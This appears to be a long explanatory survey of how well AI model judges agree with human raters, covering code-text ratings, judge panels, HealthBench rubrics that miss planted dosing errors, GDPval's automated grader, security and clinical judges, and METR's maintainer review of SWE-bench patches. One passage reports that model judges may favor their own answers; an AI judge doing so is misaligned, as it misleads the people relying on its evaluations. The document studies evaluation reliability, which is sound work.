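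On unanimous items, the bias instead favors people, who score 1.00 because the researchers chose items on which the human raters agreed. When He and colleagues selected high-consensus messages without using the held-out person's rating, human agreement fell to 0.93 for "what" and 0.76 for "why". GPT-4 still scored significantly lower on both.

### Original judges, newer models and multi-agent methods

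The researchers also tested three newer frontier models and two multi-agent methods, CodeVisionary and SE-Jury. The table shows each judge's alpha with the median rating, calculated over all items. The "Person" column shows the matched human baseline.

| | Person | Original judge | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | CodeVisionary | SE-Jury |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content adequacy, Java | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
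| Content adequacy, Python | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Conciseness, Java | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.24 | −0.01 | 0.53 | −0.19 |
| Conciseness, Python | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.55 | −0.24 |
| Fluency, Java | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Fluency, Python | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Commit messages, "what" | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
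| Commit messages, "why" | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.37 | −0.04 |
| Readability | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

The original judges scored below the matched human baseline in every row, although the difference was tiny for "why" and not significant for readability. All three newer models scored significantly below the baseline in every row. None of the five newer judges beat the original ones in more than four of the nine rows.

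Surprisingly, much stronger models did no better. One possible reason is that He and colleagues reused the original studies' prompts, which were written for older models. Another is that a model may rank texts sensibly but use the scale differently from the raters, for example by rarely giving a 5, which alpha counts as disagreement. In another experiment, on news summaries, adding four human-rated examples to the prompt made several models agree much more closely with people. The researchers thought the examples had led the models to use the scale more as people do. The results show that these judges can't simply replace a rater, but without a similar test on code texts, we can't conclude that the models understand the texts less well.

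He and colleagues propose Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA), a single number for ranking judges. For each item, H is the average distance between two people's ratings, J is the average distance between the judge's rating and the people's ratings, and R is the same average for a random scorer that uses only how common each rating is.

weight = max(0, R − H)

HCA = Σ weight × (R − J) / Σ weight × (R − H)

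On HCA, a random scorer gets about 0 and a typical person gets 1. In an example where all five ratings are equally common, an item that three people rated 5, 5 and 5 has a weight of 2, and one they rated 4, 4 and 3 has a weight of 0.67. An item rated 1, 3 and 5 has a weight of 0, because the three ratings differ more from each other than a random scorer's would differ from them. Low-consensus messages make up half of the "why" items but receive 17% of the weight. HCA therefore summarizes a judge's performance well on items where people agree, but poorly on items where they disagree.

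### Panels of model judges

In CodeVisionary, several agents each write a report and give a score, then negotiate a final score. SE-Jury combines verdicts from different judging strategies. Both ran on GPT-5.4-mini, so comparing them with that model judging alone shows what the extra opinions added.

| HCA | Conciseness, Python | "What" | "Why" | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini alone | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
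| CodeVisionary | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 1.13 |
| SE-Jury | −0.69 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 1.09 |

Negotiation helped on some criteria and hurt on others, while SE-Jury mostly did worse than the single model. The readability scores above 1 mean little, because people disagreed so much about readability that a random scorer did nearly as well as they did. The panel methods took more than ten rounds of model calls per item, and the researchers considered them too expensive to run on frontier models.

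A simpler panel averages separate verdicts or takes a majority vote. This reduces errors peculiar to each judge, but the errors they share remain however large the panel is. If errors were as correlated as those of Kohli's nine judges, averaging two judges would cut the error variance by 30% and averaging nine would cut it by 54%, but no number of judges could cut it by more than 61%. In tests of three-judge panels, *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) similarly reports that two judges were enough for an improvement and that going beyond three added little.

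Repeating the same model is even less useful. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.944 to 0.972 within juries of a single Qwen3 model, so nine runs are worth less than 1.1 independent votes. Mixing developers doesn't always lower the correlation. In Kohli's panel, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.60, compared with about 0.44 for two models from the same developer. Having the models reason step by step made their errors more alike.

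Shared errors also make unanimous verdicts less reliable. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges barely helped. *CARE* (2026) instead models what the judges' errors have in common, such as a bias toward long or formal answers. Kohli doubts that any such method can help much when a panel contains only about two independent votes.

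*SLR-Eval* (2026) shows how a large panel of judges can help. The benchmark has AI agents find flaws in real design proposals for software such as Linux and Kubernetes and suggest fixes. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each check every rubric item three times, which gives nine verdicts per item. A verdict is 1 if the agent met the criterion, −1 if it contradicted it and 0 otherwise, and the item's score is the median of the nine.

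All nine agreed on whether a criterion was met in 86% of cases. Two people independently checked 852 of the verdicts.

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| The two people with each other | 89.6% |
| One model verdict with the first person | 91.3% |
| One model verdict with the second person | 88.5% |
| Panel with the first person | 92.4% |
| Panel with the second person | 89.7% |
| Panel with both, where they agree | 95.8% |

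A single model verdict matched a person about as often as the two people matched each other. The comparison is fair because neither side combined several verdicts. Using nine model verdicts instead of one raised agreement by only about one percentage point. The 95.8% figure leaves out the criteria on which the people disagreed, which were probably the harder ones.

The remaining errors were on 32 criteria where the panel differed from the people's shared verdict. In all 32, it withheld credit that both people would have given. Averaging cannot correct a panel whose members are all too strict. Strictness matters less for ranking agents, since a judge that is equally strict with all of them can still put them in the right order. When the panel compared two agents on the same task, it gave the same order as the first person on 12 of 14 tasks and the second person on 11.

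### When a model may replace a rater

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test for deciding whether a model is good enough to use, which calculating a gap doesn't settle. The test needs ratings from at least three people, typically on 50 to 100 items.

As with the matched baseline, the researcher holds out each person in turn, then checks for each item whether the model's rating or the held-out person's is closer to the remaining people's ratings. If Ana is held out in the example above, the model wins the first summary because its 4 is one point from both Ben's and Chloe's ratings, while Ana's 1 is two and four points away. A tie counts as a win for both the model and the held-out person.

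The researcher then compares two shares of the items, those on which the model did at least as well as the person and those on which the person did at least as well as the model. The model beats the person if a statistical test supports:

model's share > person's share − ε

ε is an allowance for the lower cost of using a model. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people after a correction for running several tests.

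This test compares both the model and the held-out person against the same ratings, so it avoids the small mismatch in He and colleagues' baseline. But passing doesn't mean the model is better than a person. With ε at 0.2, the model can trail an expert by up to 20 percentage points and still win, so researchers can make the test easier by choosing a larger ε.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models from 2024 on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one of the prompts. Success depended heavily on the criterion. On photographs of skin lesions, the models passed on questions about color but struggled with shape. With a plain prompt, no model passed on MT-Bench or on the news summaries in SummEval. Adding four examples to the prompt raised the average share of people that GPT-4o mini beat on SummEval from zero to 77%. Combining models and prompts by majority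 vote did no better than giving a single model examples.

The failure on MT-Bench is consistent with the high agreement between GPT-4 and people in 2023. The test used only 120 comparisons, with about two people for each, so holding one person out usually left only one other to compare with. When people disagree a lot, a good model may fail because the results are too noisy. A poor model may also pass if the people are careless or unqualified, so Calderon and colleagues want researchers to report who the raters were and how well they agreed.

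### Disagreement as error or as information

All these methods favor a judge that agrees with the group. Calderon and colleagues prove that a judge gets the best possible score on their measure by always predicting the majority vote, or the mean on a rating scale. Agreeing with the group is the right goal if disagreement is mostly error, but if several verdicts are reasonable, the measure rewards the judge for ignoring all but one.

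Some disagreement is error. Granqvist and colleagues showed their experts five of the questions twice, and the experts gave the same rating both times in only 82% of cases. A rater who gives two different verdicts on the same answer has probably made a mistake or was unsure. Pooling several ratings is a sensible way to reduce this noise.

Other disagreement comes from unclear instructions. One of the same five experts marked only 1 of 30 answers as falling short of the assistant's intended scope, while another marked 13. A difference this large suggests they understood the criterion differently. A majority vote would just adopt the more popular reading, so it is better to clarify the rubric or have the raters discuss it, as the DevAI experts did.

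He et al. argue that there may be no single correct rating for criteria such as conciseness. Elangovan et al. also think variation in ratings is sometimes "a feature rather than a bug", since a text that one person finds readable may confuse another. Doctors who disagree about a treatment may also each have good reasons.

Agreement within a group of raters doesn't show that the group is right. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared a model's ratings of the SummEval summaries with those of the dataset's experts and crowd workers. The average correlation was 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowd. Each crowd worker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the others, so the crowd workers weren't answering at random. The experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the model did. Larger models, up to 64 times the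 size of the smallest, agreed more with the experts but not with the crowd.

The crowd's ratings varied from one news article to another but hardly differed between the 16 systems that wrote the summaries, so they were useless for choosing a system even though they were reliable. The experts' ratings did separate the systems, which makes them more useful, although Narayanan points out that this doesn't prove them right. Unlike the crowd, the experts could see one another's first scores before giving their final ones.

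Researchers should probably treat disagreement as error only after checking for the other explanations. Asking some people to rate the same item twice shows how much of the disagreement is noise, and comparing groups of raters shows whether they apply different standards. Both checks require individual ratings, which many datasets replace with an average. For matters of taste, Elangovan and colleagues suggest comparing the spread of a model's repeated ratings with the spread of people's. If half the readers find a text clear and half find it confusing, a judge that always gives it a middling rating would do badly on that measure, even if its rating matched the mean.

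## Medical advice and professional work judged by models and experts

Most people can tell whether a summary is readable, but it may take a doctor to notice that an answer recommends the wrong dose. Doctors and lawyers are expensive judges, so in many benchmarks of specialist work, experts list what a good answer should contain and a model checks each new answer against the list.

In 2025, OpenAI released two large benchmarks of specialist work, HealthBench and GDPval, and tested its own models on both. In HealthBench, a model applies criteria written by doctors. In GDPval, experts compare finished work, and OpenAI also offers an automated grader designed to predict their verdicts.

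### Criteria written by doctors

HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations in which a member of the public or a clinician asks an AI model for help. The model under test must answer the last message. According to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), doctors wrote a rubric for each conversation, with criteria such as facts the answer must include and jargon it should avoid. GPT-4.1 decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the score is the points earned as a share of the maximum. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports a total of 48,562 different criteria, or nearly ten per conversation.

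Suppose a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a feverish child, and a doctor has written these four criteria:

| Criterion | Points | Does the answer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the child's weight into account | 6 | Yes |
| Lists symptoms that need urgent care | 8 | No |
| Uses plain language | 2 | Yes |
| Recommends aspirin | −8 | No |

This answer earns 8 of 16 possible points, or 50%. The last criterion has negative points because it describes a mistake. If the answer had also recommended aspirin, which can be dangerous for children, it would have scored 0.

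The judge can apply the first criterion by checking whether the answer takes the child's weight into account, which requires no knowledge of why weight matters. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese medical models, keeps each decision equally small. GPT-5.1 receives the clinical context, the answer and a single criterion, then returns true or false with a short reason. It judges each of the 30 criteria in a case separately. If its output is unreadable, the criterion counts as unmet.

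Specific criteria also make the choice of judge less important. In the University of Oxford study *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) had three models of different strengths score 490 pairs of medical answers. One answer in each pair was correct and the other contained a false claim. With a general rubric covering qualities such as factual accuracy and completeness, the results varied a lot between judges. The judges performed more alike with rubrics that named particular facts to check.

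### How well models apply the criteria

OpenAI tested GPT-4.1 by comparing its verdicts with those of doctors. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, the model matched the doctors about as well as they matched each other. If the doctors often disagreed, the model could match them this well and still be unreliable.

Doctors can also disagree about whether a criterion belongs in a rubric. OpenAI therefore released HealthBench Consensus, a smaller version of HealthBench with 3,671 examples. AiNews reports that this version includes a criterion only if most of the doctors who reviewed it thought it suited the conversation.

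*A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026), a small study, found much closer agreement. Clinicians wrote 184 criteria for five difficult cases, based on their own ideal answers. Three models answered each case, which gave 552 expert verdicts, and three LLM judges each matched between 92.8% and 94.6% of them. The answers met only about 40% of the criteria, so a judge that marked every criterion as unmet would have been right about 60% of the time. The LLM judges did far better, probably because each criterion covered a single point. But five cases are too few to show that LLM judges would do as well across medicine.

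### Errors that no criterion covers

In the paracetamol example, an answer could account for the child's weight and still give a dose a hundred times too high. None of the four criteria mentions the dose, so the score would stay at 50%. Farrow and colleagues describe a similar case in which a hundredfold overdose left an answer's score almost unchanged.

To find out how common this is, the researchers planted errors in answers that OpenAI's o3 had written to questions from HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks. The 13 types of error included wrong doses, missed drug interactions and invented studies. A model introduced one error at a time and left the rest of the answer unchanged. A program checked the edits, and another model checked that the error was present and could plausibly affect the patient's care. The researchers then scored the original and altered answers with the benchmark's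 own rubric.

The most common result on all three benchmarks was a tie. The researchers summarized the results with this measure:

AUROC = share of pairs in which the original scores higher + ½ × share of ties

A rubric that always caught the error would score 1, and one that gave no information would score 0.5. HealthBench scored 0.599, which means the original won only about 20 percentage points more often than the version with the planted error.

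Ties would be reasonable if the planted errors didn't matter, so 12 clinical reviewers, including five doctors and four medical students, examined 117 pairs from HealthBench. Two people reviewed each pair, and in 80% of these reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. The two reviewers agreed on 69% of the pairs. Most of their disagreements involved four kinds of error, such as overconfidence, that can mislead without directly changing what a doctor does. Excluding those four kinds raised agreement to 84%.

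Wrong doses and numerical thresholds were among the errors the rubrics caught least often, although the reviewers agreed that these errors could change a patient's care. A doctor writing a rubric can predict that an answer might leave out advice to go to hospital, but can't list every number that might be wrong.

HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in April 2026, did even worse, with a score close to 0.5. It uses real conversations between clinicians and AI models, and at least three doctors reviewed every example, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026). But it averages only 2.16 criteria per question, compared with 11.45 in the HealthBench sample, and even a rubric that doctors have reviewed carefully can't catch errors in facts it doesn't mention.

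Changing the judge didn't solve the problem either. Farrow and colleagues rescored the HealthBench answers with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2, and ties were still the most common result. Adding a criterion for each type of error worked better. With these criteria, the judge caught 91% of invented evidence and 62% of treatment errors on a sample from HealthBench. However, the researchers had told the judge which type of error to look for, and it often flagged real studies as invented, particularly ones published after its training data ended.

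A simple agent judge could look for errors without knowing their type in advance. One such judge splits an answer into claims, searches for evidence on each and flags those it can't support. In a test on 380 pairs that the rubric had scored as ties, it picked out the planted error as a claim to check in 88.7% of cases and flagged 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the planted errors. But it also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers. Nobody had verified those answers, so some of the flags may have been correct, but a doctor would still have to go through them.

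These errors were artificial, so the results don't show how often models make such mistakes on their own. A rubric that misses them might still rank models correctly if all the models make them equally often, but its scores are much weaker evidence that any one model is safe. Developers also use rubric scores to train models, and that training doesn't penalize errors that no criterion covers.

The clinicians volunteered their time. The researchers' funders included Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research and a venture capital firm, Pillar VC. None of the funders they list is an AI developer.

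### GDPval: experts compare whole pieces of work

Instead of relying on a rubric, experts can compare finished work and say which version is better, which lets them respond to a fault that nobody predicted. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses this method. It describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and mechanical engineering. OpenAI paid professionals with an average of 14 years of experience to write the tasks, based on their own work, and to produce the human version of each. The experts' grades cover the 220 tasks that OpenAI has released.

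Each comparison is graded by someone from the same occupation as the task. The grader gets the request, any reference files and two or more unlabeled pieces of work, then ranks them and explains the ranking. The grader can rate an AI version as better than, as good as or worse than the human one. The models were sometimes recognizable even without labels, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

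A comparison took over an hour on average. An expert's first grading of a task took 109 minutes and cost $86 at the median wage for the occupation. Doing the work took 404 minutes and cost $361, so judging cost about a quarter as much. GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper than the human expert, which implies a cost of about 76 cents per task. Having an expert judge GPT-5's work therefore cost more than 100 times as much as producing it.

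Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, or about $170,000 at $86 each. Experts were probably faster when they returned to a task they had already graded, but people with this much experience earn more than the median wage.

In the first results, experts rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as at least as good as the human version in 47.6% of comparisons, a higher share than any other model, including those from OpenAI, which paid for the study.

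When experts compare whole pieces of work, a model can gain from neat formatting and attractive slides even if the content is no better (The Decoder, 2025). Claude did best on file types such as PDFs and slides, while GPT-5 did best on plain text. It was reasonable for the experts to consider appearance, which is part of professional work, but a single verdict doesn't show how much it counted.

A verdict of "worse" also doesn't show how bad the work is. OpenAI asked other experts to review tasks GPT-5 had lost. They most often rated its work acceptable but not as good as the human version. About 29% of all ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". Roughly 3% of all ratings were "catastrophic", for example because the work gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. In 23% of ratings, the new expert thought GPT-5 should have won.

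### GDPval's automated grader

OpenAI trained a grader based on GPT-5 to make the same comparisons. It works in a closed environment where it can run Python and open many kinds of file, so it is a simple agent judge. Patwardhan and colleagues measured its agreement with the experts by scoring a win for the AI as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0:

agreement = 1 − |first grader's score − second grader's score|

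When one grader prefers the AI's work and the other calls it a tie, that counts as half an agreement. Agreement scored this way was 70.8% between two experts and 65.7% between the automated grader and an expert. The comparison is fair because both figures are based on pairs of single verdicts.

Two graders who chose among the three verdicts at random would score 56%. Experts scored about 15 points above that and the automated grader about 10, so the five-point gap between them is about a third of the experts' margin over chance. Agreement was also highest for the weakest models, whose work is easy to tell from an expert's and usually loses. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons, so a grader that always chose the human version would do well on its work.

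The grader agreed less with experts on work by OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that models favor their own answers. Strong models also produce closer comparisons, on which experts agree less with one another. But the gap between the grader's agreement with experts and the experts' agreement with one another was smallest for models from other companies. A developer that used this grader to compare its own models with a competitor's could get a misleading result.

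The agreement figures leave out 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader often couldn't handle them or was unlikely to grade them reliably. A person with an ordinary office computer wouldn't have the problems it had. Some tasks required internet access, for example to find and download music. Three software tasks needed programming languages other than Python. The grader also had trouble with sounds other than speech, and some documents looked different because it lacked the right fonts.

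OpenAI recommends human experts for grading and describes its grader as experimental. In *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), the company calls the grader "not yet as reliable as expert graders".

### Later versions with model judges

Other groups have since used GDPval's tasks with only models as judges. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a version called GDPval-AA, which rates systems by their wins and losses, as in chess. systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* reports that the second version uses a rotating panel of three model judges instead of one, to reduce the influence of any one judge's quirks.

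*WorkFactory* (2026), which describes a method for training AI agents, reproduces the judge's instructions for version 2.1. The judge receives the task, its reference files and two submissions, along with images of the documents as a reader would see them. It must treat missing or corrupt files as real failures and must not accept a submission's claim to be correct. It must also name the criterion and cite evidence from both submissions for each difference that decides a comparison. These are sensible precautions against an overly generous judge, but they don't show whether an accountant would agree with its verdicts.

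*Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of AI's energy use, uses Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to compare AI work with the expert's version. The judge also receives the task's rubric. When the researchers compared it with two other small models, each pair gave the same verdict 72.3% to 77.2% of the time. These rates measure how often the models agree with one another, not with experts. They can't be compared directly with the 70.8% agreement among GDPval's experts, because that figure gives half credit for near misses and these don't.

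*GDP.xlsx* (2026), a newer benchmark for spreadsheet work, returns to criteria written by experts. Professionals started with tasks from their own work that leading models had failed, and wrote yes-or-no criteria for each one. Every task then went through three rounds of review. A model judges each attempt, which passes only if it meets all the criteria. The judge reads only the agent's final message, not any files the agent created. This avoids problems with fonts and file formats, but it doesn't test whether the agent can produce a usable workbook.

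### Close agreement on a hacked server

Some of the closest agreement between models and an expert comes from computer security. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents copies of disks from ten servers that the researchers had hacked. The agents had to report what had happened and recommend repairs. Security experts broke the ten cases down into 280 checkpoints, each with its own criterion and source of evidence.

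On each checkpoint, an agent can earn three points for detection, one each for finding the problem, supporting the finding with evidence and identifying the cause. It can earn two more for its repair plan, one if the proposed step is correct and one if it fully fixes the problem. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro each read the agents' reports and scored every checkpoint, and the benchmark averages their scores.

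To test the judges, a security expert graded ten agents' attempts at 60 of the checkpoints without seeing the judges' scores. Agreement between the expert and the judges was 0.94, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large differences more than small ones. Their scores differed by an average of 0.15 points, and the judges were slightly stricter.

The researchers had carried out the attacks, so the experts who wrote the checkpoints knew what the agents should find, and the judges only had to compare each report with a known answer. Averaging their scores also helped, since any two judges gave the same score only 72% to 75% of the time. Without a second security expert, we can't tell whether 0.94 is better or worse than the agreement between two people. Alibaba, which ran the study with the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, tested its own Qwen models as agents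 but didn't use them as judges.

### Lower agreement on clinical reasoning

In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) tested model judges on five kinds of clinical work. The team, led from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, collected clinicians' and AI models' answers that doctors had already scored for earlier studies. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 then scored the same answers with the published rubrics. Agreement means being within one point on a scale of 0 to 5 for the two tasks marked with an asterisk, and within 10% of the full scale for the others.

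| Task | Two doctors | Best of the three models |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses for published puzzle cases* | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Diagnoses in an emergency department* | 88% | 91% (Claude) |
| Written consultation notes | 77% | 82% (Claude) |
| Step-by-step diagnostic reasoning | 67% | 68% (Gemini) |
| Decisions about treatment and care | 95% | 84% (Claude) |

The table makes the models look better than they were overall because it shows only the best of the three for each task. No single model matched the doctors on all five tasks. The doctors and models also weren't measured in the same way, because the researchers compared the models with the doctors' agreed or average score where one was available, but compared the doctors with one another.

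The biggest differences were on diagnostic reasoning, where doctors used a 19-point rubric. Gemini agreed with the doctors on 68% of answers, but GPT-5 agreed on only 30% and Claude on 28%. Much of this gap was probably due to strictness. The doctors and Gemini both gave an average score of 74%, while GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude 57%. A judge that takes 15 points off every answer will usually fall outside a 10-point margin of the doctors' scores, even if it ranks the answers sensibly. However, a researcher can't simply correct for a harsh model, because strictness changed with the task. Claude was the harshest of the three models on the puzzle cases but the most lenient on the emergency cases.

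These results are hard to reconcile with the agreement of over 90% that Ismail and colleagues found. One likely reason for the difference is that Ismail's judges decided whether an answer contained one particular point. The 19-point rubric also gives credit for evidence for and against each possible diagnosis, so the judge must decide how good that evidence is.

Granqvist and colleagues found that experts have similar trouble with broad criteria in drug discovery. Giving the best LLM judge examples of the experts' ratings raised its overall agreement with the expert majority from 0.80 to 0.86, but that majority is less meaningful on the criteria where the experts disagreed.

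### A judge trained on doctors' scores

Buckley and colleagues also trained their own judge, PrecepTron, from Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model. On diagnostic reasoning, training on 93 scored answers to two cases raised its agreement with doctors from 46% to 61%. On the puzzle cases, training raised agreement from 82% to 92%, the same as the agreement between two doctors. Putting five scored examples in the prompt was less dependable and lowered agreement on the consultation notes from 76% to 67%.

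PrecepTron is small enough to run on a single high-end graphics processor, so a hospital can use it without sending patient records to another company. It rescored the answers from five published studies and reproduced their main findings without new grading by doctors. This shows that it can replace the original doctors as graders, but not that their grades were right, because it learned their preferences, including any bias they had.

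A model that copies doctors' scores also copies the faults in their rubrics. In one experiment, the researchers gave GPT-5 only the beginning of each case and had PrecepTron score its answers. With about the first 40 words, GPT-5 earned at least 80% of the available points on all four diagnostic reasoning cases. On the puzzle cases, its list of ten possible diagnoses included the right one 42% of the time. The researchers suspect that the rubrics, which were meant to measure reasoning, reward good guesses based on a patient's age and main symptoms.

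Having experts' scores is still better than having none. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compared five model judges of an AI coach for dental hygiene students, but no dental expert graded the coach's answers. One judge reported false claims that none of the others found, and without expert grades the comparison can't show whether that judge was wrong or the others missed them. The paper presents its checks as a way to choose judges for experts to test, and leaves that test for later work.

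## Code patches and benchmark tasks reviewed by engineers and agents

Code is easier to check than medical advice because a computer can run it. In SWE-bench Verified and similar benchmarks, hidden unit tests determine whether an AI agent's patch (a set of changes to a project's code) passes. In 2026, two organizations had experts check whether such tests pass and fail the right patches. METR, which studies the abilities of AI systems, had software maintainers review patches that had passed the tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit in which AI agents and engineers looked for faults in the tasks and tests.

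### Four maintainers and 296 patches

Maintainers decide which changes an open-source project accepts, or merges. For its March 2026 study, METR recruited four maintainers by cold email: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. All three projects are part of SWE-bench Verified, and the study covered 95 of that benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches from earlier runs by the research group Epoch AI, and 265 of those patches had passed the tests. The main analysis uses only those 265 and assumes that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests.

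The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally do, and METR didn't tell them who or what had written each patch. They approved each patch or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how close it was to being ready to merge. They couldn't run their projects' usual automated checks, so METR told them the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them not to reject patches for lacking new tests, which worked in the AI's favor.

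### Adjusting for strict reviewers

METR also gave the maintainers 47 patches by human developers, all of which the projects had merged in the past. The maintainers approved only 68% of them. METR therefore measured the AI patches against that rate instead of against 100%:

adjusted merge rate = merge rate of AI patches / 0.68

A model with a merge rate of 34% would have an adjusted rate of 50%. METR published the gap between test scores and merge rates before and after this adjustment, and the other figures in the table are derived from those two gaps.

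| Average of the five models | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a patch that passes the tests | 58% | 58% |
| Tasks with a patch that a maintainer would merge | 23% | 33% |
| Gap between the two | 34.9 points | 24.2 points |
| Share of test-passing patches that a maintainer would merge | 40% | 58% |

METR says maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. By these figures, the rejection rate is about 60% before the adjustment and 42% after it.

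The adjustment is rough because the 68% comes from only 47 patches. The true rate could plausibly be from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 15 and 29 points. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The division also assumes that maintainers never approve a bad patch. If they approved one bad patch in ten, about 51% of the test-passing patches would be fit to merge instead of 58%. The maintainers may also have recognized some of the human patches, since that code is already in their projects. This would have raised the 68% and made the AI patches look worse by comparison.

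The low approval rate for human patches could be because a different maintainer merged the patch originally or because the project's standards have changed over the years, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the maintainers contradicted themselves. On average, they considered the human patches 90% of the way to being ready, and they rated about 85% of them at least 80% of the way there. Still, one maintainer's rejection is weak evidence that a particular patch is bad. The average over 265 patches is much more dependable, and even the low end of the range above leaves a clear gap.

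### Why maintainers rejected patches

Maintainers who rejected a patch chose among three main reasons: the code was poor (for example, verbose or inconsistent with the project's conventions), it broke other code, or it failed to fix the reported problem. Unit tests don't measure code quality, so rejections for the first reason reflect a stricter standard than the tests do. The other two reasons concern whether the code works, which the tests were supposed to establish. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors.

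The reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches had functional errors. Claude 4 Opus had fewer patches that failed the tests and more whose only fault was poor code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved on code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models.

METR repeated the analysis with a lower threshold, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being ready. The unadjusted gap fell from 34.9 to 23.8 points, so about a third of it came from patches that were nearly ready.

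The adjusted gap was 18 points on scikit-learn, 23 on Sphinx and 43 on pytest. One person reviewed all the pytest patches, so the larger gap there may be due to unusually high project standards or an unusually strict reviewer.

Maintainers also approve patches that later need repair. Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 merged patches by AI agents and 5,044 by people in the same projects. The odds of a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' patches. Human annotators and an LLM judge confirmed which later changes were fixes, and the judge agreed with people (a kappa of 0.78) about as well as people agreed with one another (0.77). The later fixes show that a merge isn't a perfect reference label. The higher odds for agents' patches don't show that reviewers were more lenient with AI, because agents and people may have worked on different kinds of change.

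### One attempt by older models

METR claims that someone who takes a benchmark score at face value may overestimate how useful an agent is without feedback or better prompting. It doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing code that maintainers would merge. They had one attempt at each task and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR also thinks that better prompting could fix many of the problems with style and project conventions.

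The size of the overestimate depends on the measure. METR also estimated each model's time horizon, the time a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon was about 50 minutes when tests judged its patches and 8 minutes when maintainers did. METR considers these estimates unstable because few of the benchmark's tasks are very short or very long.

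The newest of the five models was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025, so the results can't show how large the gap is now. Merge rates improved 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but METR calls the evidence for this weak. When METR left out GPT-5, which wasn't the leading model on its release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, well within the margin of error. According to The Decoder, study co-author Joel Becker argued on X that AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even a two- to tenfold shortfall would soon close.

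METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) is limited in a different way, because METR's own staff reviewed the patches, which covered only one model and 18 tasks. Human solutions to those tasks changed over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study. Because of these differences, comparing the two studies can't show how much models improved in between.

### Good patches that fail the tests

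A good patch can also fail the tests. METR had the maintainers review 31 failed patches for 27 bug reports, and they found valid patches for only one of the reports. But METR didn't choose these patches at random, and other evidence suggests that tests reject good patches more often than this.

One task in SWE-bench Verified is to stop a date-entry form from crashing when someone submits a very large year. The hidden test requires the program to return exactly "0-0-0", a value that isn't in the bug report. A patch that stops the crash and returns the submitted values, as the form already does for other invalid dates, will fail.

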